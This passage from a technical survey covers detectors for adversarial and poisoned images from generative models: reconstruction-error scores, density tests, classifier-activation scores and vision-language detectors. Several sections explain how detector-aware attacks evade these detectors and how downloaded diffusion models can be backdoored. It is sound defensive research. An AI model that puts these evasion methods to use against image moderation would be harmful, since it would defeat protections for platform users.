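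Even detectors with excellent results on some generators can be much less accurate on unfamiliar ones. In *Look Closer* (2026), the frequency-based detector FreDect was 84.4% accurate on compressed images from ProGAN, 62.9% on those from BigGAN and 50.3% on a collection called WFR. UnivFD's accuracy ranged from 99.3% on ProGAN to 69.4% on StyleGAN2. A moderator who doesn't know where an image came from can't know which of these figures applies.

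Compression may remove the traces of an attack but leave the image able to fool a classifier. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) perturbed ImageNet photographs by at most 2 of the 255 brightness levels until an undefended classifier got every one wrong. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the classifier got 15% right and still misclassified the other 85%, although the attack wasn't designed to survive compression. Images from a poisoned generator could survive compression better or worse than these, but operators of a moderation system shouldn't assume that recompressing uploads makes them harmless.

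### Three ways to measure reconstruction error

Another kind of score measures how accurately a generative model can rebuild an image. An ordinary photograph may contain details that a generator can't produce, whereas the generator's own outputs don't, so the model should rebuild a generated image with less error. The model need not be the suspect generator and is usually a public one.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, used the fact that DDIM, the sampling method without fresh noise, can be run approximately in reverse. Their program starts with the image and calculates its way back to the noise from which the diffusion model would have produced something like it. It then denoises from there to obtain a rebuilt image. Writing $I$ for the way to noise and $R$ for the way back, the score is the absolute difference at each pixel:

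$$\mathrm{DIRE}(x) = |x - R(I(x))| .$$

This gives a picture of the differences rather than a single number, so Wang and colleagues trained a second network to classify these pictures as coming from real or generated images. They rebuilt the images with a diffusion model trained on bedroom photographs, using 20 steps by default. Their test sets included images generated by other models.

The round trip is slow, and small errors can build up along the way. Luo, Du and colleagues (2024), in *LaRE²*, replaced it with a single step. Their program compresses the image with Stable Diffusion's encoder $\mathcal{E}$, adds a known noise sample $\epsilon$ in one jump to step $t$, and runs the denoising network once to estimate that noise. The error is

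$$L_\epsilon = \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big).$$

Luo and colleagues square this error at every position and average it over four noise samples, with $t = 200$. Training a diffusion model reduces the same quantity, but here it is calculated for one image and kept as a map instead of a total. In a comparison of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, the mean error was higher for the real ones at every noise level they plotted. It was also higher in detailed regions than in smooth ones, so they fed the map to an image classifier to help it weigh different parts of the picture. Extracting the map is about eight times as fast as DIRE, which needed more than two seconds per image on their hardware. The classifier was still much worse at recognising images from generators it hadn't trained on.

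Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, left out diffusion altogether. Generators such as Stable Diffusion contain an autoencoder, which consists of the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ that compresses an image and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ that expands it again. The program passes the image through both and measures the distance $d$ between what went in and what came out:

$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x,\, \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big).$$

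The distance is LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds internally to the two pictures and agrees better with human judgments of similarity than pixel differences do. If several autoencoders are available, the program takes the smallest distance. The method requires no training beyond setting the threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, AEROBLADE caught 96.3% to 99.9% of the images from each of seven generators. Three of these were versions of Midjourney, whose autoencoder isn't public, but Stable Diffusion 2's was a good substitute. Adding one or two denoising steps to the round trip made almost no difference, and adding many made detection worse.

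Ricker and colleagues also ran DIRE with its published code and models, and it labelled almost every image as generated, including the real ones. They suspect an accident in the training data, where the difference pictures had apparently been saved as JPEG files for real images and as lossless PNG files for generated ones. The detector could therefore have learned to tell the file formats apart.

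*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a related bias in GenImage, a large benchmark whose real photographs are JPEG files. One reconstruction score seemed to improve under compression. Saving all images at the same quality beforehand halved this apparent improvement, and nearly all of the rest came from images made by one generator, BigGAN. The AUC of a second version of the score fell, as expected, from 0.835 to 0.775 as compression increased. Anyone who tests a detector on clean and poisoned generators should also save all images at the same quality first, because the differences they are looking for may be much smaller than those between file formats.

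*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) and *Fragile Reconstruction* both found that detectors based on reconstruction error are fragile under deliberate attack.

### Clean and poisoned copies with the same decoder

A score helps a user who already knows that the pictures are synthetic only if it differs between images from a clean and a poisoned copy of the same generator. When the poisoning alters the generator's weights, the score probably differs very little.

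CRAFTed-Diffusion alters the denoising network but leaves the decoder unchanged. The decoder creates ripples when it enlarges the grid, and AEROBLADE measures only how well the autoencoder can rebuild the picture. Images from the clean and poisoned copies of the model should therefore carry much the same trace.

The part of this argument about the decoder has good evidence. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studied pictures in which Stable Diffusion had repainted one region, and found a faint artifact across the whole picture, including the areas that were not repainted. Passing real photographs through the autoencoder without any diffusion produced errors in similar places, with a correlation of 0.60 with the changes from repainting. The paper attributes the artifact to the decoder. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) goes further for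 generated music, finding that with one common way of enlarging a signal, the network's architecture determines the positions of the spurious peaks, regardless of its training data or learned weights.

Ricker and colleagues tested AEROBLADE on images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, which have different denoising networks but share an autoencoder. For every one of these images, the shared autoencoder gave the smallest error of the three they tried. The average precision, a summary over all thresholds on which 1 is perfect, was 0.992 for one version and 0.991 for the other. The score can identify the autoencoder behind an image but can't distinguish these two denoising networks. A clean and a poisoned copy of Stable Diffusion v2 also share an autoencoder, and their denoising networks are similar by design, so the score should not be able to tell them apart either.

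We are still only inferring that the two copies would score alike, since nobody seems to have run these detectors on both. The inference could be wrong if the altered network produces unusual compressed images, which the autoencoder then rebuilds less accurately. The resulting shift in scores might show up in an average over many pictures, but it would be hard to detect in a single picture with a threshold chosen to separate photographs from generated images.

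The digit generator works directly on pixels and has no separate decoder, so AEROBLADE doesn't apply to it. Its clean and poisoned versions share an architecture, so any ripples would probably appear at the same frequencies, though training from scratch could make them stronger or weaker. Reconstruction scores are also poorly suited to handwritten digits, which are mostly plain background. Ricker and colleagues found that simple areas are easy to rebuild even in real images, and that generated images with little detail, such as logos, are harder to detect.

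Scores that use the denoising network are more promising here. Somebody could train a diffusion model on clean digits and use it to calculate the LaRE² error. If perturbations are unusual among clean digits, this model should estimate the noise less accurately for images that contain them. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) names dependence on the rebuilding model as a main weakness of reconstruction methods, because results may not carry over to unknown generators. For finding poison, this dependence could be an advantage if the rebuilding model has learned only from clean images, because the score then roughly measures how probable the image is.

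### Low probability as a warning sign

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) bases a detector directly on probability. Its premise is that adversarial images mostly lie where the distribution behind the training data has low probability. A classifier has seen few examples from these regions, which would explain why it makes mistakes there and why different classifiers make similar ones.

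Testing this requires a density model, which assigns a probability to any image. They used PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it. The probability of the image is the product of the probabilities of its values:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

These products are extremely small, so it is usual to take the negative logarithm to base 2 and divide by the number of values. The result is called bits per dimension, and a higher figure means a less probable image. To turn it into a test, Song and colleagues rank a new image $x'$ among the $N$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and calculate

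$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : p(x_i) \leq p(x')\,\}}{N+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the training images that are no more probable than the new one. If the new image is less probable than all of them, the p-value is $1/(N+1)$. Clean images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In one study, researchers changed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8 brightness levels to fool a classifier that was right on 92% of clean ones. A density model assigned systematically lower probabilities to the altered images, even though it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Detection worked best on attacks that made larger changes and was weaker on DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Random noise also lowered the probability, although it did far less harm to the classifier. A low probability is therefore a sign that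 an image is unusual, which could be due to a noisy camera just as well as an attacker.

Uesato and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later with a density model that gave CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.02 bits per dimension. They set the threshold at 4.68, which gave a 1% false alarm rate on clean images, and detected 99.7% of the adversarial ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an image at the threshold needs about 5,100 more bits than an average one. The model therefore assigns it a probability about $2^{5100}$ times lower.

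They then made a detector-aware test. The original attack minimises a quantity $J$ that becomes negative when the classifier is wrong. They added the negative log-probability from the density model and minimised

$$J(x) - \lambda \log p(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the probability gets. This produced adversarial images that the density model rated as *more* probable than the originals. With the same threshold, the detector caught 0% of them. The result is from 2018 and concerns one density model, so it doesn't settle how later detectors would do. But it is enough to refute the idea that adversarial images must be improbable under such a model.

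### Rebuilding perturbed images with a diffusion model

Lorenz and colleagues adapted DIRE to perturbed photographs. As in DIRE, they took each image back to noise and rebuilt it with a diffusion model trained on ordinary images. They then trained a classifier on the rebuilt image rather than on its difference from the original. They expected the rebuilt versions of perturbed images to show recognisable patterns, because perturbed images lie slightly outside what the diffusion model has learned.

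For their datasets, they collected 10,000 benign images and 10,000 successful attacks, with no overlap, and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an accuracy of 97.4% and an AUC of 0.997 against AutoAttack. It had an accuracy of 95.4% and an AUC of 0.990 against projected gradient descent, which Beerens and colleagues used to make their poison. The table shows a selection of the ImageNet results.

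| Attack | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 1/255 | 93.2% | 95.0% | 8.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 4/255 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 95.8% | 97.5% | 6.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | No fixed limit | 88.9% | 90.1% | 12.4% |
| DiffAttack | No fixed limit | 99.9% | 100% | 0.2% |

These are strong results, but some of the false positive rates are too high for a moderator. If 100 of 10,000 uploads carried the weakest perturbation in the table, the detector would catch 95 of them and raise about 860 false alarms. It is also slow because it needs many more denoising steps than DIRE, which uses 20. Accuracy on that perturbation was 53% with 250 steps, barely better than guessing, 93.2% with the default 1,000, and 96.1% with 2,000.

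A more serious limitation is that the detector hardly recognised attacks missing from its training data. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the detector alongside other defences. The outputs of a poisoned generator would be an unfamiliar attack unless the defender already had some examples to train on.

DiffAttack is the closest of these attacks to a poisoned generator because its misleading content passes through a generator. It maps a photograph into a diffusion model's internal representation, changes it there and generates a new picture from the result. The classifier detected almost all of these images, but the benign images were photographs, so it may have learned to tell generated pictures from photographs instead of adversarial pictures from harmless ones. The attack also produced smaller images, to which Lorenz and colleagues added a black margin before rebuilding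 them. If the benign images didn't have the same margin, the classifier could have detected the attack from the margin alone. A test for poisoning would need harmless pictures from a clean generator as its benign class.

### How probable are the images from a poisoned generator?

PixelDefend's premise compares an adversarial image with a clean distribution, whereas a poisoned generator has a distribution of its own. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of its training images comes from an adversarial distribution $a$ and the rest from a clean distribution $p$. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would give an image $x$ the probability

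$$q(x) = (1-\pi)\,p(x) + \pi\,a(x) \;\geq\; \pi\,a(x).$$

Taking logarithms shows that encoding an adversarial image takes at most $\log_2(1/\pi)$ more bits under $q$ than under a model of the adversarial images alone. For 20% poisoning, that is 2.3 bits for the whole image. The threshold of Uesato and colleagues allowed for a difference of about 5,100 bits, though on a different dataset. A density model trained on the poisoned data would therefore not score the adversarial images as unusual. Neither would the poisoned generator, if a defender used it to check its own output.

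The defender needs a model trained only on clean images. The answer then depends on $p(x)$, which can be small or large. There is some reason to expect it to be small for the digits. Perturbations from projected gradient descent lowered the probability of photographs in both experiments with PixelCNN. MNIST backgrounds are mostly pure black, so a density model should assign a very low probability to even a faint grey pattern there.

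However, a clean diffusion model might not produce perfectly black backgrounds either. Its harmless digits could then look improbable for the same reason, and a threshold chosen on MNIST itself would flag clean and poisoned generators alike. The threshold would have to be chosen on a clean generator's digits instead. This experiment would be easy to run, and we could learn more about the poisoned digits from it than from further tests on perturbed photographs.

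Setting a threshold on an image's probability under one generator is less likely to work with CRAFTed-Diffusion. The two generators produce such similar images that an image probable under one is likely to be fairly probable under the other. Any remaining difference would be easier to find by comparing the image's probability under both.

An attacker who expects a probability test could also perturb the training images with the combined objective of Uesato and colleagues, which makes images both adversarial and probable, and then train the generator on them. It is unknown whether a diffusion model would preserve both properties. If it did, even a density model trained only on clean data would not flag the generated images.

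The supposedly clean model may also be poisoned, since most defenders would have to download it. In *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) tampered with diffusion models of the kind defenders use to clean images or to certify a classifier's robustness. The models worked normally on ordinary inputs, but when an image contained the attacker's trigger, they steered it towards a distribution the attacker had chosen. Li and colleagues didn't test detectors, but a detector that rebuilds images relies on the same component, so anyone using it to check a downloaded generative model has to trust a second downloaded model.

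## Scores computed from classifiers' activations and answers

A defender who has the target classifier can run a suspect image through it and examine the label, how strongly the classifier favours that label over the others, and the activations, which are the numbers each layer computes. A poisoned digit must change at least one of these, since otherwise the classifier would label it correctly. Detection depends on whether the change stands out from the ordinary variation among harmless images.

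### Confidence and energy

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_i p_i .$$

The softmax temperature $T$ is usually 1, and higher values make the class probabilities more even. A detector flags images with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), on the assumption that the MSP is lower when the classifier's answer is wrong.

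Some attacks leave the classifier unsure. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) notes that adversarial images are often easy to spot if the attack stops once the wrong class has a probability of around 50%, because the predicted class tends to have a higher probability on clean images. But an attacker can continue until the classifier is confident. In the paper's experiments, forcing an attack to imitate the softmax probabilities of clean images made the pictures look worse.

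MSP's results vary a lot between datasets, even when the attacker ignores the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports results for MSP on a model that labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Against Carlini-Wagner perturbations, MSP's AUC on one version of the model was 0.58 for photographs from STL-10 and 0.995 for those from Tiny-ImageNet.

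Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T} .$$

For $T = 1$, the two scores satisfy $\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_i z_i + E(x)$. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. A detector flags images with high energy, assuming that an unfamiliar image provides little evidence for any class. Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks how probable an image is, and report an average false positive rate 18.03% lower than with softmax confidence for a CIFAR-10 classifier. However, they were trying to detect unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones. A perturbation that strongly raises the logit of a wrong class lowers the energy, which makes the image look more familiar.

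### Distances between features

Scores can also use the features from an earlier layer. Let $v(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$, and let $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the features of clean images in class $c$. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (v(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (v(x)-\mu_c) .$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from the clean images relative to how much they normally vary in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01. Moving an image by 1 from the mean along the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same move along the second adds 100. Detection with this distance assumes that the clean images of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud and that adversarial images fall outside every cloud.

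Images wrongly assumed to be clean can distort the estimates of $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses robust estimates. One of them uses only the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact group. The subset is commonly about half the data, which gives the most protection, or three quarters. This could help a defender who has to calibrate a detector on images of uncertain origin. If 20% were poisoned, a subset of three quarters could leave them all out, provided they lie apart from the clean images in feature space.

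Scores that measure how far an image's activations are from those of real images may not detect poisoned images. If a poisoned 3 has the features of a real 8, its activations can be well within the range of those of real 8s, giving it a low score. A defender who knows the requested label could measure the distance to real 3s instead, which should be large. But a badly drawn 3 from a clean generator would also be far from real 3s, so this is mostly a finer version of counting the classifier's misreadings.

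Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks at how an image's neighbours spread out around it. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $v(x)$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a clean reference set, the usual estimate from $k$ neighbours is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1} .$$

If points are spread evenly on a flat sheet, doubling a circle's radius takes in about four times as many of them, and in $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$. The average of $-\log(r_i/r_k)$ is then about $1/m$, so the formula returns roughly $m$. The assumption is that the neighbourhood of an adversarial image extends in more directions than that of a clean one. *AdvFlow* (2020) describes a detector by Ma and colleagues that feeds LID values to a simple classifier. That classifier must be trained on adversarial images from some chosen attack, so it depends on what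 the defender already knows.

Detectors that use activations also depend on one particular network. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector to a new classifier by training additional modules to translate the new activations into a form the old detector can use. This worked better overall than training a new detector, but not always when data was very scarce, and it still required adversarial images made for the new classifier. Someone who has downloaded a generator to make training images for a classifier does not have the trained classifier or adversarial images made for it.

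### Attacks on the scores

Small changes to an image can change these scores as well as the classifier's label. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) repeatedly adjusted an image in the direction that most increased a detector's score. After a very small perturbation, a photograph of a crab that the detector had scored as entirely normal scored as an outlier. An attacker could use the same technique to flood a moderator with false alarms, or reverse it to hide adversarial images.

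In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four detectors. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 per pixel to fool a standard ResNet-18 classifier and the detector at the same time.

| Score | AUC | Successful attacks that passed the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.027 | 99.4% |
| Energy | 0.019 | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.006 | 100% |
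| Trained classifier on activations | 0.030 | 98.0% |

AUCs near 0 mean that the adversarial images looked more normal than the clean ones, so a defender could flag images that look too normal. But an attacker who expected this could stop earlier and aim for an average score.

### A verifier trained with activation signatures

In the same paper, Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose a detector that starts from what they call activation signatures. For each class $c$, they compare clean images of that class with adversarial images that the classifier wrongly assigns to it. They record activations from eight late layers and select a set $\mathcal{I}_c$ of up to 256 coordinates that best separate the two groups.

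For each selected coordinate $j$, the signature stores the median activation $\mu_{cj}$ of clean images and a measure of spread $\rho_{cj}$. The spread is the median absolute deviation from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for Gaussian data. Medians keep a few odd images from distorting the signature. The distance from an image to the signature of class $c$ is

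$$d_c(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_c|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}_c} h\!\left(\frac{a_j(x)-\mu_{cj}}{\rho_{cj}}\right), \qquad h(q) = \begin{cases} q^2/2 & \text{if } |q|<1,\\ |q|-1/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is the activation of coordinate $j$. The function $h$ is quadratic for small deviations and linear for large ones, so a single extreme activation can't dominate. A second quantity compares $d_c$ with the distances to the other classes, mainly the closest. The penalty $G(x,c)$ combines $d_c$ with this second quantity and is small when the activations look like those of a clean image of class $c$.

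The final detector doesn't use the signatures. They serve only to make difficult training examples for a verifier $g$, a second network that begins as a copy of the classifier $f$. For a training image with correct label $y$ and a chosen wrong label $r$, the program looks for a perturbed image $u$ that minimises

$$\ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\,G(u,r),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The first term makes the classifier see the wrong class, the second makes the verifier lose sight of the right one, and the third makes the activations resemble those of the wrong class. The verifier then learns to give these images their correct labels without changing its answers on clean images too much.

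To check a new image, the classifier chooses a label $\hat y$ and the verifier computes

$$A(x) = 1 - p_g(\hat y \mid x),$$

where $p_g(\hat y \mid x)$ is the verifier's probability for that label. The detector flags the image if $A(x)$ exceeds a threshold for class $\hat y$, chosen so that about 5% of clean images exceed it.

Against detector-aware projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, the verifier had an AUC of 0.791 and detected 38.8% of the successful attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. With the separate thresholds for each class, which flagged 5.55% of clean images, 57.2% of the attacks passed. Results were nearly the same for two other attacks with the same per-pixel limit, neither of which was used to train the verifier. These results are much better than those of the four scores in the table.

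The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but not its detection of attacks. A verifier trained without them had an AUC of 0.832 and let through 51.1% of the attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead removed the training on difficult examples, the AUC fell to 0.010 and 99.8% of the attacks passed. The paper therefore supports training a second classifier on attacks, but it doesn't establish that adversarial images leave a reliable pattern in the activations.

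The verifier accepted 95.6% of the adversarial images made with an L2 attack that was not used in its training. Some of this failure may be due to larger perturbations, since the attack allowed an L2 size of up to 3.0, whereas changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of only about 1.7. For STL-10's 96 × 96 pixel images, the same calculation gives about 5.2, so the L2 attack had a tighter limit than the others if the test used images of that size. On STL-10, 37.6% of the L2 attacks passed, compared with 51.3% for projected gradient descent. The L2 results are more relevant to the poisoned digits because Beerens and colleagues also limited their perturbations by L2 size.

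### False alarms when adversarial images are rare

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 images were adversarial, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate flagged 495 clean ones. At that rate, the verifier would catch only 39 of the 100 adversarial images, so about 7% of the images it flagged would be adversarial.

A stricter threshold helps a little. At a 1% false positive rate, the verifier detected 21.5% of the attacks, so it would flag about 22 adversarial images and 99 clean ones. About 18% of the flagged images would be adversarial, but the verifier would miss the other 78 adversarial images. For the L2 attack, it detected only 2.7% at a 5% false positive rate. A flagged image would then be adversarial about 0.5% of the time, less often than an image picked at random.

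Flags are more likely to be correct when all the images come from one poisoned generator. With 20% of the training digits perturbed, the classifier misread 16.8% of the digits the generator produced. If the verifier performed as well on such images as it did on perturbed photographs, about 61% of the flagged images would be adversarial. But if the generator is clean, every flag is false, and the user doesn't know in advance whether the generator is poisoned.

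### Two detectors for vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. CLIP, a widely used design, turns an image and a description into vectors of length 1 that point in similar directions if the image and description match. It can label an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

*Response Profiles*, the paper that tested MSP on such a model, compares each image with 70 general descriptions instead of just the names of the classes. The descriptions fall into seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. If $z(x)$ is the vector for the image and $t_i$ the vector for description $i$, the responses are

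$$s_i(x) = z(x)^\top t_i .$$

The program condenses these 70 numbers into a profile of 43, most of which describe the level and spread of the responses in each category. Others measure how far the responses are from those of clean images, or how much they change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. Another looks for inconsistent answers. It links descriptions with similar meanings and computes

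$$\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(s_i(x)-s_j(x))^2 ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. The sum is large when closely related descriptions match the image to very different degrees. A small neural network learns to separate the profiles of clean and adversarial images.

On CIFAR-10, the category statistics alone detected 74.1% of projected gradient descent attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Adding the responses to slight changes raised this to 88.3%, and using the full profile raised it to 92.9%. Detectors trained only on projected gradient descent also detected four other attacks, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.998 across three datasets and three versions of the model.

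In detector-aware tests, the profiles' average AUC over three attacks dropped to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.693 and 0.732, and LID reached 0.656 and 0.648. Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the profiles remain informative under attack, but these figures call for some caution. In *Learning to Verify*, a Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 0.006 under direct attack. The two detectors use different networks and only one ignores correlations, but the gap is so large that the attacks on the profiles were probably weaker. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give little detail on how their attacks took the detector into account.

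*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which examines the activations of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers in text. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary has 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time. The model processes an image as a series of tokens, each representing a small part of the picture. If feature $i$ has activation $a_{i,t}(x)$ at token $t$ and is active at $n_i(x)$ tokens, its score is

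$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\,\cdot\,\log(1+n_i(x)) .$$

The score can be high because a feature is very active in one place or active across much of the picture. The program averages this score over known adversarial images and over clean ones, and keeps the 256 features whose averages differ most. For a new image, it computes the average number of these features active per token, and flags the image if that number is higher than it is for 98% of a set of clean images.

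How well the detector caught a new attack depended on which layer its features came from. The researchers selected features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, then tested the detector on the newer M-Attack. With features from a late layer, it caught 35%, 58% and 30% of the adversarial images in three datasets. With features from an early vision layer, it caught 91%, 98% and 83%, and with a combination of three layers, it caught 99%, 99% and 90%. The paper suggests that different attacks leave similar traces in fine texture but affect the overall content differently. Features from an early layer might also detect images made by a poisoned generator, if the generator reproduces the fine texture of its training images instead of smoothing it away.

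The false positive rate was less stable. With features and a threshold chosen on medical images, the combined detector caught all 100 images perturbed by FOA-Attack in a set of ordinary pictures. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were adversarial, was 81.9%, so it also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean images instead of the intended 2. A threshold set on photographs could similarly flag too many images from a clean generator.

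SAEgis has an advantage when a defender has few known attacks to learn from. With only ten adversarial examples and 800 clean images, it achieved an F1 score of around 80% (F1 combines precision with the share of attacks detected). A few confirmed bad images from a generator might therefore be enough to start looking for more. However, the paper reports no test against attackers who take the detector into account, so its results are little evidence of how well SAEgis would detect images designed to avoid activating those 256 features.

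### Disagreement between classifiers

A defender can also run the image through a second classifier and flag it if the labels differ. This assumes that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to the target classifier. The second classifier must resist the attack and also be accurate, because any clean image that only one of the classifiers mislabels causes a false alarm.

In *Learning to Verify*, the classifier got 93.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and the verifier got 85.7%. They must disagree on at least 7.7% of clean images, so flagging every image on which they disagree could not have kept the false positive rate at 5%. The defender can instead set a threshold on the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. Comparing labels is easier with digits, because two classifiers that each get 99% of test digits right can disagree on at most 2% of them.

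This method fails when an adversarial image fools both classifiers in the same way, because their answers then agree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) suggests that adversarial images transfer less between networks that learn from different kinds of target. Its network learned several representations of each label's meaning instead of the usual class probabilities. The paper tested this network on images perturbed to fool a separate network, VGG-19. Such images are easier to resist than images made to fool the detector itself.

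Dai and colleagues took images made to fool ResNet-50 and tested them on two Inception networks, one ordinary and one hardened against perturbations. The comparison helps in judging whether a hardened classifier is a good choice for the second opinion. Some of the attacks changed a finished picture, while others generated one from noise.

| Attack | Starting point | Ordinary Inception fooled | Hardened Inception fooled |
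|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Finished picture | 38.6% | 14.6% |
| DiffAttack | Finished picture | 43.9% | 30.9% |
| U-BigGAN | Noise | 35.3% | 40.6% |
| AdvDiffuser | Noise | 20.0% | 24.4% |
| AdvDiff, chosen wrong label | Noise | 14.9% | 19.4% |
| AdvDiff, any wrong label | Noise | 42.7% | 60.1% |

Hardening helped against both attacks on finished pictures but against none of the four that started from noise. The small differences could reflect lower accuracy on generated pictures. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the 60.1%, because AutoAttack also started from generated pictures and the hardened network misclassified only 14.6% of its pictures. The table gives an upper limit on missed detections, since two classifiers can both be wrong and still give different labels.

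The results on digits are similar. When the attacker targeted a hardened LeNet directly, projected gradient descent succeeded on 25.6% of MNIST digits and AdvDiff on 88.6%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier was also trained on perturbed copies of existing images, so its advantage over the simpler scores may shrink on images from a poisoned generator.

An attacker who knows both classifiers can target them together. For example, the verifier without special training let through 99.8% of such attacks, although it was an unusually easy target because it started as a copy of the classifier. Somebody who poisons a generator could likewise perturb the training images to fool several classifiers at once. A defender would do better with a second classifier that the attacker doesn't know about.

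### Images without an original

None of these scores requires an original image for comparison, so a defender can also compute them for generated images. However, their thresholds and training examples come from photographs and perturbed copies of photographs. *Generative Models for Security* (2021), a survey, says that adversarial images made without an explicit perturbation can bypass some detectors.

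Searches in October 2026 found no test of MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance, LID or the newer detectors on images that AdvDiff had sampled from noise. In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues tested defences that process the image or harden the classifier, but no detector that uses activations. Zhang and colleagues included images from Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to make perturbations look more natural, but Diff-PGD starts from an existing picture rather than from noise.

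One known way to detect adversarial images is to check whether the classifier changes its answer after a simple operation, such as reducing the number of brightness levels. Some published defence results provide indirect evidence of how well this would work. When AdvDiff aimed for a chosen wrong label, 99.8% of its images fooled ResNet-50, but only 15.8% still succeeded after this operation. For the version that accepts any wrong label, success fell from 99.5% to 52.6%. If the defended classifier was the same ResNet-50, its answer must have changed for at least 84% of the images in the first case and at least 46.9% in the second. Resizing and padding the images at random had a similar effect.

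This is the most encouraging result for images made from scratch, and it fits with how much slight image changes contribute to the response profiles. The test is incomplete because Dai and colleagues don't report how often the same operations change the label of a harmless generated picture, and they didn't design their attack to survive the operations.

As with the rebuilding detector of Lorenz and colleagues, the harmless images in such a test should come from a clean generator. When Song and colleagues asked people to distinguish between ordinary digits in the dataset and adversarial ones generated from scratch, people were right 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A detector could learn the same visible differences. Confidence thresholds should also be set for each class, because some classes, such as cassette players, may have a low MSP even without tampering.

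In the tests of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, the attacker could adjust each image until it passed the detector. A poisoned generator can't do this, so the scores of its pictures could vary more and some might be easier to detect. But the attacker can prepare for a known detector during training. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) trained a GAN to produce adversarial images directly, with a loss that lets it adapt to specific defences. Nobody seems to have trained a diffusion model this way against any of the activation scores, so we don't know how well its pictures would evade them.

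## Statistical tests on batches of images

All the scores so far use one image at a time. A defender with many images from the same source can also test them together, which may reveal a difference too small to detect in a single image.

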